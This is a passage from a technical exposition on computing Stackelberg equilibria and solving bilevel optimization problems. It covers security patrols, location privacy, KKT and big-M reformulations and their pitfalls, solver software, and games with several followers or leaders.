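Even a crude method reaches that guarantee when the leader's payoffs are non-negative. The leader picks a type at random and commits to whatever would be best against that type alone. In the example this means p = 0.5 or p = 0.2, which earn 1.5 and 2.2 against the real mix of types. The average is 1.85, while the guarantee is only half of 2.2, or 1.1. If the leader has no probabilities for the types and wants to do as well as possible against the worst one, there isn't even a crude guarantee, because it is NP-hard to tell a game where the leader can secure 1 from a game where it can secure only 0.

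These results describe the worst case, and practitioners still solve many Bayesian games. Paruchuri and colleagues wrote a mixed-integer program in which yes-or-no variables record how each type responds. This lets the solver discard large groups of combinations of responses without examining each one. It was much faster than listing every combination.

### Security patrols

That program became the basis of ARMOR, a system that began scheduling checkpoints and canine patrols at Los Angeles airport in 2007. *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games* (Letchford, 2013) lists later systems for placing air marshals on flights and scheduling Coast Guard patrols in Boston. The defender leads by committing to a random schedule, and the attacker watches the patrols before picking a target.

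A real attacker might not watch the defender before acting, which makes the game closer to a simultaneous one. The defender can often use the same strategy anyway, because in many security games the defender's optimal commitments are also Nash equilibrium strategies. Korzhyk and colleagues (2011) proved this for games in which any patrol that can guard a set of targets can also guard any part of that set. The condition can fail for air marshals, for example, if a marshal who flies out must also fly back.

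### Games played out over time

In the games so far, the follower responds once. In many others, the players move several times, and the leader commits in advance to what it will do at every point it might reach. Modelers draw such games as trees, where each branching point is either a player's decision or a chance event.

Chance is enough to make the problem hard. Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games*, adapt an earlier proof that shows why. The follower can pay 10 and end the game, which gives the leader nothing, or let chance pick one of three items. At the chosen item, the follower can accept a loss that benefits the leader, or refuse. After a refusal, the leader either imposes the same loss, with no benefit to itself, or lets the follower off. Averaged over the chance move, the items are worth this much:

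| Item | Leader's gain | Follower's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 |

If the leader commits to punishing refusal at an item, the follower gains nothing by refusing and accepts, assuming it breaks ties in the leader's favor. But each such threat makes the game less attractive to enter. If the follower's losses would add up to more than 10, it stays out and loses 10 instead. The leader does best by threatening at items 2 and 3, which earns 12. Threatening at item 1 alone earns 9, and threatening at item 1 together with either of the others earns nothing. Threatening to punish only some of the time doesn't help, because a follower who might escape punishment refuses, and the leader gets no benefit from that item.

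This is the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, and it is NP-hard. It is also easy to approximate, and so are these games. Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues (2015), in *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games*, sorted the cases for a leader who can randomize at each of its decision points:

| Game on a tree | Finding the best commitment |
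|---|---|
| Players take turns, no chance moves | Polynomial time |
| Players take turns, with chance moves | NP-hard, but polynomial time to within any chosen margin |
| Some moves are simultaneous | NP-hard, with no approximation method given |

All three become polynomial if the leader can also send the follower signals tied to its own future moves.

A stochastic game has no fixed end. The players move between states, each with its own payoff table, and their actions and chance determine the next state. The difficulty depends partly on the leader's memory. The 2012 paper proves that the problem is NP-hard, with or without signals, if the leader can remember only a fixed number of past steps. Such a leader has to act the same way after histories that differ only in forgotten steps, so one choice has to suit all of them. With unlimited memory but no signals, the problem is still hard, because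 the knapsack game can be written as a stochastic game. With both unlimited memory and signals, *Efficiently Solving Turn-Taking Stochastic Games with Extensive-Form Correlation* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2024) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for games in which the players take turns.

### When there are too many actions to list

An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the number of actions is of little use if an action is a route through a city or a set of investments, because the number of actions then grows exponentially with the size of the map or the list. Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues (2019) studied such games in *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria of Large General-Sum Games*. In one of them, each player pairs up points in a network. The follower wants its pairs to overlap with the leader's, and the leader wants overlap with a relabelled version of the follower's pairs. Each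 player can compute a best response quickly, which would be enough to find the equilibrium if the game were zero-sum. In this game, however, even getting arbitrarily close to the leader's best payoff is NP-hard.

Some games have a structure that reduces the number of possible responses. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game*, by Liu, Ni and colleagues, studies two players who divide fixed budgets among several battlefields and share each battlefield's prize in proportion to what they spent there. With 20 battlefields, the follower could contest any of 1,048,575 sets of battlefields. Liu and colleagues proved that only 20 of these sets can be the follower's response to an optimal commitment, which let them compute the commitment in polynomial time.

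### Blurring data against the best attack

A single linear program is enough to solve one game from privacy research, even though the game is nonzero-sum and the follower has an enormous number of strategies. A phone sends its user's location to a service that lists nearby restaurants, but sometimes reports a false location to protect the user's privacy. The best way to choose what to report depends on how an attacker will guess the true location from the report, and the best way to guess depends on how the phone chooses its reports. In *Privacy Games*, Shokri (2014) calls this a dependency loop.

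Suppose the user is at home 60% of the time and at a clinic 40% of the time. If the attacker believes every report, the phone should always report the other place. An attacker who works this out will reverse every report and always be right, so the phone should switch to reporting the true location, and so on, as in matching pennies.

Shokri makes the user the leader, who commits to a set of blurring probabilities that the attacker knows. Let π(s) be the probability that the true place is s, p(o|s) the probability of reporting o from there, and d(g, s) the privacy the user keeps if the attacker guesses g. When the attacker answers report o with guess g, this adds

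Σₛ π(s) p(o|s) d(g, s)

to the user's average privacy. The attacker picks the g that makes the sum smallest. Mixing several guesses can't do better, since an average is never below its smallest term. Call the smallest value x(o). The user's privacy is then the total of x(o) over all reports.

The trick from the maximin program now works again. In place of "smallest", Shokri writes one inequality per guess:

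x(o) ≤ Σₛ π(s) p(o|s) d(g, s), for every report o and every guess g.

The user minimizes the average loss of service quality, subject to these inequalities and to the x(o) summing to at least the required privacy. A solver could set some x(o) below the attacker's true minimum, but that would only make the privacy requirement harder to meet, so any blurring that satisfies the constraints provides at least the required privacy. The attacker's strategy no longer appears in the program.

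In the example, let a wrong guess be worth 1 unit of privacy and a false report cost 1 unit of quality. Let a be the chance of a false report from home, and b the chance of one from the clinic. The inequalities are:

| Report | If the attacker guesses home | If the attacker guesses clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Home | x(home) ≤ 0.4b | x(home) ≤ 0.6(1 − a) |
| Clinic | x(clinic) ≤ 0.4(1 − b) | x(clinic) ≤ 0.6a |

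If the user requires privacy of 0.3, meaning the attacker is wrong at least 30% of the time, the minimum quality loss, 0.6a + 0.4b, is also 0.3. One solution is a = 0 and b = 0.75, where the phone always reports the true location at home and reports "home" on three out of four clinic visits.

On the fourth visit the report reveals exactly where the user is, because the guarantee holds only on average. To fix this, Shokri adds differential privacy, which limits how much more likely a report can be from one place than from another. This limit is also a set of linear inequalities. If it is a factor of three, the lopsided solution is no longer allowed, but lying 30% of the time in both places satisfies all the constraints and still gives a loss of 0.3.

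Conitzer and Sandholm's method would need a separate program for every way of assigning a guess to each report, which is 300^300 programs on a map of 300 cells. Shokri's method needs only one because the user's quality loss doesn't depend on the attacker's guess, and the privacy requirement depends only on the lowest error the attacker can achieve. Ties between guesses don't matter either, because it makes no difference which guess achieves that error.

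*Protecting Location Privacy*, an earlier paper by Shokri, Theodorakopoulos and colleagues, poses the problem the other way round, maximizing privacy subject to a limit on quality loss. That game is zero-sum, since the user tries to raise the attacker's average error and the attacker tries to lower it. The quality limit restricts the user's strategies but doesn't change either player's objective. When the user instead minimizes quality loss under a privacy guarantee, the game is no longer zero-sum, because the attacker still wants a small error and gains nothing from the user's quality loss.

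The two versions can still recommend the same blurring. In the example, a quality limit of 0.3 allows privacy of at most 0.3, and each extra unit of quality the user gives up adds one unit of privacy. Privacy cannot rise above 0.4, because an attacker who ignores the reports and always guesses home is wrong only 40% of the time. Shokri and colleagues found that privacy also reached a ceiling for each user in location traces from Lausanne, beyond which losing more quality did not help. Their optimal blurring also protected users better than the popular method of reporting one of the few nearest places at random, especially when the quality limit was tight.

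Shokri also ran the later program on Lausanne traces and found that requiring both kinds of privacy reduced utility no more than the stricter of the two did alone. The main practical limit is the program's size. With 300 cells, it needs 90,000 inequalities for the attacker's guesses, and differential privacy between every pair of cells adds about 27 million. Shokri found that dropping the constraints between distant places saved much of the computing time and lost little privacy.

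## Solving games with continuous decisions

When the follower chooses a quantity or a plan rather than one of a few actions, the modeler can't solve a separate program for each response. The follower's problem has to be replaced by conditions that only its best responses satisfy. The general bilevel program is to

maximize F(x, y) over x and y, subject to G(x, y) ≤ 0, where y minimizes f(x, y) subject to gⱼ(x, y) ≤ 0 for every j.

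The leader chooses x and the follower chooses y. G contains the leader's constraints, the gⱼ are the follower's constraints, and f is the follower's cost (the negative of its payoff). The outer maximization is over y as well as x, so it breaks ties between the follower's best responses in the leader's favor. The methods below therefore compute the strong version, and the weak version needs the treatment described earlier.

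### Four ways to remove the follower's problem

If the follower's best response is given by a formula, such as y = 6 − x/2 in the quantity duopoly, the modeler can substitute it into the leader's objective. The substitution is exact if the follower has a single best response to every x and the formula holds for every x the leader may choose. The duopoly formula holds only for x up to 12.

Substitution can also work without a formula for the follower's response. *A Sensitivity-Based Method for Bilevel Optimization Problems* (Nolasco, King and Vassiliadis, 2025) describes a method that solves the follower's problem at the current x, calculates how the response would shift if x changed slightly, and uses that slope to improve x. The slope exists if the follower's problem is strictly convex and meets some further regularity conditions, which mainly rule out constraints on the verge of starting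 or ceasing to matter. A linear problem is not strictly convex, so Nolasco and colleagues add a tiny multiple of y² to the objective that the follower minimizes. This also breaks ties between the follower's best responses, but it selects the smallest y, which may not be the one the leader prefers.

The most common method replaces the follower's problem with its KKT conditions. Each constraint gets a multiplier μⱼ, which measures how much the follower's cost would fall if that constraint were slightly looser. The conditions are that y satisfies the constraints, that no multiplier is negative, that the derivative of f + Σⱼ μⱼgⱼ with respect to y is zero, and that

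μⱼ gⱼ(x, y) = 0 for every j.

This last condition is called complementarity. Either a constraint binds, meaning that it holds with equality, or its multiplier is zero.

In the duopoly, the follower's cost is −(12 − x − y)y and its only constraint is y ≥ 0. The derivative condition is x + 2y − 12 − μ = 0, and complementarity requires μy = 0. If μ = 0, then y = 6 − x/2. If y = 0, then μ = x − 12, and since μ cannot be negative, this case requires x ≥ 12. These conditions reproduce both parts of the follower's response.

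Salas proves that the KKT version has the same global solutions as the original if, for every x, the follower's problem is convex and its constraints meet a technical requirement called a constraint qualification. Convexity ensures that any local minimum is also global. Linear constraints always meet the requirement, and convex constraints meet it if some y satisfies all of them with strict inequality (Slater's condition).

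A constraint can violate this requirement simply because of how it is written. Salas gives an example in which the follower has cost x²y and the constraint y² ≤ 0, which forces y = 0. The leader minimizes (x − 1)² + y², so it should pick x = 1. But the derivative condition is x² + 2μy = 0, and since y is zero, only x = 0 satisfies it, so the KKT version returns x = 0. Writing the constraint as y = 0 removes the error.

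A third method uses the follower's lowest possible cost at x, called the value function V(x), and requires that f(x, y) ≤ V(x). This is exact even if the follower's problem isn't convex, as Dempe notes in *Transformation of Bilevel Optimization Problems into Single-Level Ones*. However, V rarely has a formula, and it often has kinks. The inequality also can't hold strictly, because the follower's cost is never below V(x). In the duopoly it reduces to (y − 6 + x/2)² ≤ 0, a squared constraint like the one that caused trouble in Salas's example. Standard solvers rely on constraint qualifications that fail at every feasible point of this reformulation.

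Duality avoids computing V. If the follower's minimization problem is convex, it has a dual, a maximization over the multipliers, and every feasible value of the dual is a lower bound on the follower's cost. If the follower's cost at a feasible y is no higher than one of these bounds, y is optimal. The modeler can therefore add the multipliers as variables and require f(x, y) to be at most the dual's value. When the follower's problem is convex and satisfies Slater's condition, the reformulated problem has the same global solutions as the original. If the follower's problem is linear, this requirement can be written as a single equation, but the equation contains products of x and the multipliers.

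| Method | When it is exact | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute the response | One best response to every x | A formula or a smooth response is needed |
| KKT conditions | Convex follower, constraint qualification | Complementarity |
| Value function | Always | V is rarely known and not smooth |
| Duality | Convex follower, Slater's condition or linear constraints | Products of x and the multipliers |

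### How a constant that is too small gives a wrong answer

Complementarity is hard for solvers because it requires one of two numbers to be zero, which is not a linear condition. The standard remedy, from Fortuny-Amat and McCarl (1981), uses a binary variable, which can only be 0 or 1, and a large constant M. Suppose the leader maximizes 2x − y with x between 0 and 4, and the follower minimizes 10y subject to y ≥ x and y ≥ 0. The follower always picks y = x, so the leader's payoff equals x and reaches its maximum of 4 at x = 4.

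Let λ₁ be the multiplier for y ≥ x and λ₂ the multiplier for y ≥ 0. The KKT conditions require that

λ₁ + λ₂ = 10, λ₁(y − x) = 0 and λ₂y = 0.

To encode the first product, the modeler adds a binary variable z₁ and writes

λ₁ ≤ Mz₁ and y − x ≤ M(1 − z₁).

λ₁ must be zero if z₁ is 0, and y must equal x if z₁ is 1. A second binary variable, z₂, likewise forces either λ₂ or y to be zero. This gives a mixed-integer linear program, which ordinary software can solve. Whichever number is not forced to zero can be at most M, so M must be large enough that this limit doesn't change the solution.

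Suppose the modeler sets M = 5, which looks safe because x and y never need to exceed 4. The multipliers must add up to 10 and neither can exceed 5, so both equal 5. Both binary variables must then be 1, which forces y = x and y = 0. The solver therefore reports x = y = 0, the only feasible point, as optimal.

| M | Solver's result |
|---|---|
| Below 5 | No feasible solution |
| From 5 to just below 10 | x = 0, y = 0, leader gets 0 |
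| 10 or more | x = 4, y = 4, leader gets 4 |

Raising M from 5 to 9 and solving again doesn't reveal the mistake, because the answer stays the same and so looks reliable. Checking whether any multiplier has reached its limit doesn't reveal it either, because both multipliers can still be 5 when M = 9.

The right M also depends on the units of the follower's cost. If the modeler divides that cost by 10, the follower behaves as before, but the multipliers now add up to 1 and M = 5 is large enough.

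An M that is far too large causes numerical errors because solvers accept binary variables that are only very close to 0 or 1. If a solver treats 0.000001 as zero and M is ten million, a multiplier that should be zero can be as large as 10.

In this example, the KKT conditions give a safe M, because neither of two non-negative numbers that add up to 10 can exceed 10. When no such bound is available, the modeler can avoid M by having the solver branch on the complementarity conditions. The solver first ignores these conditions and solves a linear program. If the solution violates a condition, the solver creates two new programs, one with the multiplier set to zero and one with the constraint binding, and repeats the process on each. It can discard any branch that can't beat the best solution found so far. With m conditions, there may be 2^m combinations to examine, but the solver can usually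 discard many of them. Many solvers accept such conditions directly as SOS1 constraints. Salas finds that neither this method nor a correct M is clearly better.

### What has been proved about M

In *There's No Free Lunch*, Kleinert, Labbé and colleagues (2019) studied how hard it is to verify a given M when both players' problems are linear. It is sufficient that M doesn't exclude any corner of the set of feasible multipliers, but they proved that no polynomial-time method can check this unless P = NP. A less demanding test is that M leaves the follower an optimal set of multipliers for every choice the leader may make, but checking this is as hard as solving the original bilevel problem. They concluded that there was no hope of an efficient general method for verifying or computing a correct M.

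Buchheim (2023) showed in *Bilevel linear optimization belongs to NP and admits polynomial-size KKT-based reformulations* that the conclusion about computing M was wrong. It may be hard to find the smallest correct M, or to check one that somebody else has chosen, but a modeler can compute in polynomial time a value that is certainly large enough. Buchheim's method uses a bound on how large the coordinates of a corner can be. With m equations and whole-number data, the bound is m! times the largest number on the right-hand side times the largest coefficient to the power m − 1. For ten equations with no number above 10, that is about 3.6 × 10¹⁶. This number is short enough to write down, but a solver working with ordinary precision can't use it reliably.

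Checking is still hard after the solver has returned an answer. Ketkov and Prokopyev (2026) proved in *On Big-M Reformulations of Bilevel Linear Programs* that deciding whether the returned solution is optimal for the original problem is coNP-complete, even when the players' objectives are fully opposed. A better plan would quickly prove the answer wrong, but no polynomial-time method can confirm every correct answer unless P = NP.

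Their proof relies on the same kind of failure as the example above. They take any problem of choosing 0 or 1 for each item in a list and write it as a bilevel program in which setting M = 1 rules out every plan except all zeros. The solver returns that plan as optimal, and confirming this would require showing that no other plan in the original problem is better. Ketkov and Prokopyev also show that a solution found with an unverified M has no useful guarantee of being even approximately optimal.

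### Why linear problems become hard

Bilevel programs are hard even when every objective and constraint is linear, because a follower with a linear problem can restrict the leader to yes-or-no choices. Suppose the leader picks x between 0 and 1, and the follower makes y as large as possible subject to y ≤ x and y ≤ 1 − x. The follower sets y to the smaller of x and 1 − x, so if the leader must keep y at zero, x can only be 0 or 1. Any linear problem with binary variables can therefore be written as a linear bilevel program, which makes linear bilevel programs NP-hard. Even checking whether a given point is a local optimum is NP-hard.

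Buchheim also proved that, for linear bilevel programs, the question of whether the leader can reach a given payoff belongs to NP, which means that a "yes" answer has a proof that can be checked in polynomial time. In the strong version, the proof is a list of the follower's variables that determine its optimal solution. Once that list is fixed, the remaining conditions are linear. A similar but longer proof works for the weak version. Linear bilevel programs can therefore be converted efficiently into mixed-integer programs, which justifies the usual practice of solving them with mixed-integer solvers.

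None of this applies when the follower's choices must be whole numbers. The follower's problem is then not convex, so the KKT and duality methods are not exact, and the leader may have no best choice. In an example from Salas, the leader picks x between 0 and 1 to minimize x − y, where y is the follower's choice, the smallest whole number that is at least x. Any x just above 0 makes y equal to 1 and brings x − y close to −1. But at x = 0 the follower picks 0 and x − y jumps to 0, so the leader can't reach −1, even though the follower never has a tie.

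### Local optima that the original problem doesn't have

The KKT version is equivalent to the original problem only for global solutions. Many nonlinear solvers stop at a local solution, where no small change improves the objective. Dempe illustrates the danger with an example from his work with Joydeep Dutta. The follower maximizes y subject to x + y ≤ 1 and −x + y ≤ 1, so y = 1 − |x|. The leader minimizes (x − 1)² + (y − 1)². The leader's best choice is x = 0.5, which gives y = 0.5 and an objective value of 0.5.

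At x = 0 and y = 1, the leader's cost is 1. Moving to x = 0.1 gives y = 0.9 and lowers the cost to 0.82, so this point is not a local optimum. But a solver working on the KKT version can still stop there. Both of the follower's constraints bind, and any two non-negative multipliers that add up to 1 satisfy the KKT conditions. If the solver arrives with multipliers of 0 and 1, the second constraint must bind as long as its multiplier stays positive. Then y = x + 1, which the first constraint allows only when x is zero or negative, so every small move raises the leader's cost. To move right, the solver would first have to make a large change in the multipliers, to 1 and 0.

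Dempe and Dutta proved that, for a convex follower whose constraints are sufficiently regular, a point is a local optimum of the original problem exactly when it is a local optimum of the KKT version for every valid set of multipliers. The KKT version therefore can't have a false local optimum where the multipliers are unique, as they are when the gradients of the binding constraints are linearly independent. Dempe warns that a modeler can't count on this when the follower's constraints depend on x. He also finds the same false optimum in three duality versions of the problem. If a solver stops where several of the follower's constraints meet, the modeler should therefore restart it with other multipliers or from other values of x.

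### Followers whose problems aren't convex

If the follower's problem isn't convex, the KKT conditions also admit local minima, and sometimes maxima, that are not best responses. The economist James Mirrlees pointed this out in a paper he wrote in 1975 and published in 1999. In his example, the follower maximizes

x·exp(−(y + 1)²) + exp(−(y − 1)²).

This payoff has two peaks, one near y = −1 with a height of about x and another near y = 1 with a height of about 1. The follower chooses the higher peak, so y is near 1 when x is below 1 and near −1 when x is above 1. The leader minimizes (x − 2)² + (y − 1)², so it would prefer x = 2 and y = 1. The best it can do is x = 1, where the peaks are equally high and the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favor by choosing y near 1. The leader's objective is then about 1.

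The KKT version also allows x = 1.99 and y = 0.895, which would give the leader a lower cost of about 0.01. But this y is at the lower peak of the follower's payoff. If the leader chose x = 1.99, the follower would choose y = −0.98 instead, raising its payoff from 1.04 to 2.01. The leader's cost would then be about 3.9, much higher than if it had chosen x = 1.

Mirrlees was criticizing the first-order approach, a method economists used to design incentive contracts. In such a contract, an employer leads by offering a wage that depends on output, and a worker follows by choosing how much effort to make. Economists replaced the worker's choice with the condition that a little more effort would bring no gain. But when a worker is offered a large bonus for reaching a target, that condition may hold at two local optima, one with little effort and one with enough effort to have a good chance of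 the bonus.

William Rogerson proved in 1985 that the approach is valid under two conditions on how effort affects output. First, higher output must be stronger evidence of high effort, which makes the optimal wage rise with output. Second, each extra unit of effort must reduce the chance of falling below any given output by less than the unit before, which is a strong form of diminishing returns. Together, these conditions make the worker's expected payoff concave in effort, so a local optimum is a global one. Many common probability distributions violate the second condition. In 1988 Ian Jewitt gave alternative conditions that also restrict the worker's attitude to risk.

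A solver using the KKT version can sometimes abandon the correct answer even if it starts there. In *Necessary optimality conditions for multiobjective bilevel programs*, Ye (2010) gives an example in which the follower minimizes y³ − 3y subject to y ≥ x − 3, and the leader picks x between 0 and 4 to minimize (x − 0.5)² + (y − 2)². The true optimum is x = 1 and y = 1, where the leader's objective value is 1.25. But y = 1 is a local minimum for the follower at every x, so the solver can lower x to 0.5 and appear to reduce the leader's objective value to 1. At x = 0.5 the follower prefers y = −2.5, which raises that value to 20.25.

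Ye recommends using the KKT conditions and the value function together. The value function excludes responses that are only locally optimal. The KKT conditions are then logically redundant, but including them makes it more likely that the true optimum satisfies the equations solvers use to identify a solution. The modeler still needs the value function, so this approach is practical mainly when the follower's problem is small enough to solve globally many times.

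### What software does and doesn't guarantee

Deriving KKT conditions by hand is slow and easy to get wrong, and several packages now do it automatically. *BilevelJuMP.jl* (Dias Garcia, Bodin and Street, 2022) describes a Julia package in which the user writes the leader's and follower's problems separately and marks which variables and constraints belong to each. The package derives the follower's KKT conditions and passes the combined problem to a solver. Earlier tools such as GAMS EMP and YALMIP mostly required the follower to have a linear or quadratic objective and linear constraints. BilevelJuMP also accepts conic constraints, a broad class of convex constraints.

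A mixed-integer solver can find the global optimum if the problem has a suitable form and any M used is valid. A nonlinear solver returns a local optimum of the KKT version, which may not be an optimum of the original game. Users choose both the solver and the method of encoding complementarity, and Dias Garcia and colleagues built the package partly to let them compare these choices on the same model.

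*Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) presents BLVPY, a Python package that automates more of the work. The user writes the follower's problem in nearly ordinary mathematical notation. BLVPY accepts the problem only if it can show that the problem is convex, using a library of functions and rules for combining them. It then converts the problem to a standard form and derives the KKT conditions.

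BLVPY avoids M by replacing exact complementarity with the requirement that the products of multipliers and slacks add up to at most a small number ε. A constraint's slack is the distance by which it fails to bind. BLVPY starts with ε at 0.1 and reduces it in steps to 0.000001, beginning each search from the previous solution. Zhu and Boedecker prove that the cost of the follower's response is then at most ε above the minimum. Even so, y can be far from the true response when very different choices have similar costs. If the follower's cost curves upward at least as strongly as y², an ε of 0.000001 keeps y within 0.001 of the true response.

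This guarantee concerns only the follower. The combined problem is still not convex, so BLVPY can return a poor local optimum for the leader. Starting from several random points reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The user must also ensure that the follower's problem always has a solution and satisfies Slater's condition, because the package can't check either from the formulas. In one demonstration, the follower is a loaded truss, which settles into the shape with the least energy, and the leader distributes material among its bars. BLVPY found a design that deformed about 30% less under the load than a uniform one of the same volume, though a better design may exist.

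### Solving the follower's problem again

The modeler can check a solution from any method by fixing the leader's choice, solving the follower's original problem again, and comparing the result with the reported response. If the follower's cost is lower in the new solution, the reported y was not a best response. If the cost is the same but y differs, the two responses are tied. In either case, the modeler should recalculate the leader's payoff and recheck any leader constraints that involve y. Zhu and Boedecker, whose package includes this step, warn that replacing the reported response with the new one can violate those constraints or select a tied response that is worse for the leader.

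The new solution must be globally optimal. If the follower's problem isn't convex, a local solver started from the reported y may return y even when the follower has a better choice.

The check tests the follower's response, not the leader's choice, so it misses some of the errors described above:

| Source of the error | Reported x and y | Follower's response when solved again | Result for the leader at another x |
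|---|---|---|---|
| Two peaks (Mirrlees) | 1.99 and 0.895 | −0.98 | x = 1: cost about 1 instead of 3.9 |
| M too small | 0 and 0 | 0 | x = 4: payoff of 4 instead of 0 |
| False local optimum | 0 and 1 | 1 | x = 0.1: cost of 0.82 instead of 1 |
| Squared constraint | 0 and 0 | 0 | x = 1: cost of 0 instead of 1 |

The follower changes its response only in the first case. Salas's proof implies that, with a linear follower and exact arithmetic, a solution found with too small an M always contains a best response, because the binary variables still force one number in each pair to be zero. Kleinert and colleagues warn that such a solution may not contain a best response, but this doesn't apply under those conditions. The small M only removes good choices for the leader. The check is more useful when M is too large, because rounding can then let through a response that isn't optimal.

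The modeler can test the leader's choice by trying other values of x, solving the follower's problem at each, and calculating what the leader would get. A single better result proves that the reported solution isn't optimal. The last column of the table shows that one trial is enough in each of these examples.

If no trial does better, the single-level relaxation, in which the leader also controls y, may prove that the best solution found is optimal. In the example with M, the leader can get at most 4 in the relaxation. Since x = 4 achieves this with the follower's true response, it is optimal. The relaxation also confirms that x = 0.5 is optimal in Dempe and Dutta's example. In Mirrlees's example, it shows only that the leader's objective can't be below zero, while the lowest achievable value is about 1. When a gap like this remains, the modeler can report the best value found and the bound.

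## Modelling several followers or several leaders

A leader's commitment makes the follower's choice a function of the leader's, which removes the best-response loop between them. A loop remains between any players who choose at the same time, such as two followers who respond to the same commitment or two leaders who each make one.

### Three firms in one market

Add a third firm to the quantity duopoly, so that three firms with no costs face a price of 12 minus their total output. Firm 1 leads with output x, and firms 2 and 3 follow with y and z. The followers' best responses are

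y = (12 − x − z)/2 and z = (12 − x − y)/2.

Firm 2 sees x, but its best output also depends on z, so the leader has to predict a Nash equilibrium between the followers for each x. In this game the only equilibrium is y = z = 4 − x/3, and the price is also 4 − x/3. The leader earns x(4 − x/3), which peaks at x = 6. Each follower then produces 2, and the profits are 12 for the leader and 4 for each follower.

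A modeler who treats the two followers as one firm gets a wrong forecast. If the leader produces 6, a single follower would produce 3, leaving the leader a profit of 18. Two competing followers produce 4 between them, which reduces the leader's profit to 12. The leader's best output is 6 in both models, but that result depends on this simple demand curve.

If firms 1 and 2 both lead, with outputs x and w, firm 3 follows with output 6 − (x + w)/2, which also equals the price. Firm 1 maximizes x(6 − (x + w)/2), so its best response to the other leader is x = 6 − w/2, and firm 2's is w = 6 − x/2. These are the same formulas as in the simultaneous duopoly, so each leader produces 4.

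| Order of moves | Outputs | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three at once | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 9, 9, 9 |
| One leader, two followers | 6, 2, 2 | 2 | 12, 4, 4 |
| Two leaders, one follower | 4, 4, 2 | 2 | 8, 8, 4 |
| One after another | 6, 3, 1.5 | 1.5 | 9, 4.5, 2.25 |

In the last row, each firm has its own level, so the analyst can work backwards from the third firm without having to solve for two firms' choices at the same time.

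The two leaders earn 8 each, less than the 9 they would earn if nobody led, but neither would give up its lead. If the other firm leads, a firm earns 8 by leading too and 4 by following. If the other firm doesn't lead, a firm earns 12 by leading and 9 by moving with everyone else. In the duopoly, the leader gained from commitment because it was the only firm that had committed.

### Which equilibrium the followers reach

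The followers in this market have one equilibrium for each x. In other games they have several, and the leader's payoff depends on which one they reach. If they reach the one the leader likes best, the leader has an optimal commitment under mild conditions. The theorem Salas gives mainly requires closed and bounded sets of choices, continuous costs, and at least one commitment that leaves the followers with an equilibrium.

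That assumption asks more of several followers than of one. A single follower who breaks a tie in the leader's favor loses nothing. Several followers may earn very different amounts in different equilibria, so they have their own reasons to prefer one. Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader*, show how badly a hopeful leader can do. The leader and two followers each choose 0 or 1. The followers get nothing if their choices differ, and otherwise earn these amounts:

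| Leader's choice | Both followers choose 0 | Both followers choose 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 each | 3 each |
| 1 | 1 each | 100 each |

The leader's payoff is minus the followers' total. Every entry in the table is an equilibrium between the followers. A leader who expects the equilibrium that is best for the leader chooses 1, hoping for −2, but both followers prefer the equilibrium that gives them 100 each, which leaves the leader with −200. Choosing 0 guards against the worst equilibrium and guarantees the leader at least −6.

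A leader who guards only against exact equilibria may still not be cautious enough. In another example from Li and colleagues, two followers each pick a non-negative number, and each one's payoff rises toward 1 as both numbers grow, but never reaches it. If either number is positive, at least one follower can gain by picking a larger one. The only exact equilibrium is therefore for both to pick zero and earn nothing, since neither can then gain by moving alone. A leader who plans for this equilibrium expects a payoff of 4. But if both followers pick very large numbers, each is very close to a best response, and the leader's plan earns about 0, when a different choice would have guaranteed 1. Li and colleagues therefore let the followers fall short of a best response by a small amount, find the leader's worst case, and shrink that amount toward zero.

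The leader may also be able to choose the equilibrium by changing the followers' game. Suppose a leader asks two followers for a total of 10 units, and each follower's cost is half the squared difference between the total and 10. Any split that adds up to 10 is an equilibrium. If the leader adds β(a² + b²) to each follower's cost, where a and b are their outputs and β is a small positive number, there is a single equilibrium, in which each follower produces 10/(2 + 2β). Each produces 4.55 at β = 0.1 and 4.95 at β = 0.01, and this output approaches 5 as β shrinks.

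*Induced Stackelberg Equilibrium Seeking via Iterative Tikhonov Regularization* (Cianchi, Sanjab and Grammatico, 2026) builds a general method on this idea. The leader picks a selection rule, which is a strongly convex function of the followers' choices, and adds β times this function to every follower's cost. At each step the leader tries two slightly different decisions, compares its own costs, moves in the better direction and reduces β towards zero. The leader doesn't need to know the followers' costs. Without a selection rule, this trial and error can fail. In one of the paper's examples, the followers have a line of equilibria, and if they keep switching between points on it, the leader's decisions never settle.

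Cianchi and colleagues tested the method on a simulated community of 13 members who trade electricity with each other at prices set by a manager. The rule favored local generation and light use of the main grid, and the manager's cost fell and then leveled off. Their theorem guarantees only a stationary point, where small changes bring no first-order improvement, and it requires the followers' game to have convex costs and satisfy a condition called monotonicity. The bigger practical limit is that the leader must be able to add a term to the followers' costs. A community manager can do this through its members' bills, but a firm can't do it to its competitors. A leader without that power should look at the worst equilibrium instead.

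### Coordinating followers with private signals

Conitzer and Korzhyk (2011) point out in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* that, for a game given as a payoff table, finding the followers' Nash equilibrium that is best for the leader is NP-hard, and hard even to approximate. They let the leader commit to a probability for every outcome of the game, rather than only to its own mixed strategy. The leader publishes these probabilities, draws one outcome, plays its own part, and privately tells each follower which action to take. Obeying must be in each follower's interest.

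One linear program finds the best such commitment. With a single follower, let p(a, b) be the probability that the leader plays a and recommends b. The program is to

maximize Σ p(a, b) u(a, b), subject to Σₐ p(a, b) f(a, b) ≥ Σₐ p(a, b) f(a, b′) for every recommendation b and every alternative b′,

where u and f are the leader's and follower's payoffs and the probabilities add up to 1. In the two-by-two game, the follower obeys "Left" if Up-Left is at least as likely as Down-Left, and obeys "Right" if Down-Right is at least as likely as Up-Right. The best solution puts half the probability on Up-Right and half on Down-Right, for a payoff of 2.5. The follower always hears "Right", so the signal carries no information.

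A leader with one follower never needs such signals, as the comparison with correlated equilibrium showed, but the single program can still save time. Conitzer and Korzhyk found that it usually ran much faster than 50 separate programs on games with 50 actions per player, though in early tests it seemed to scale less well to larger games.

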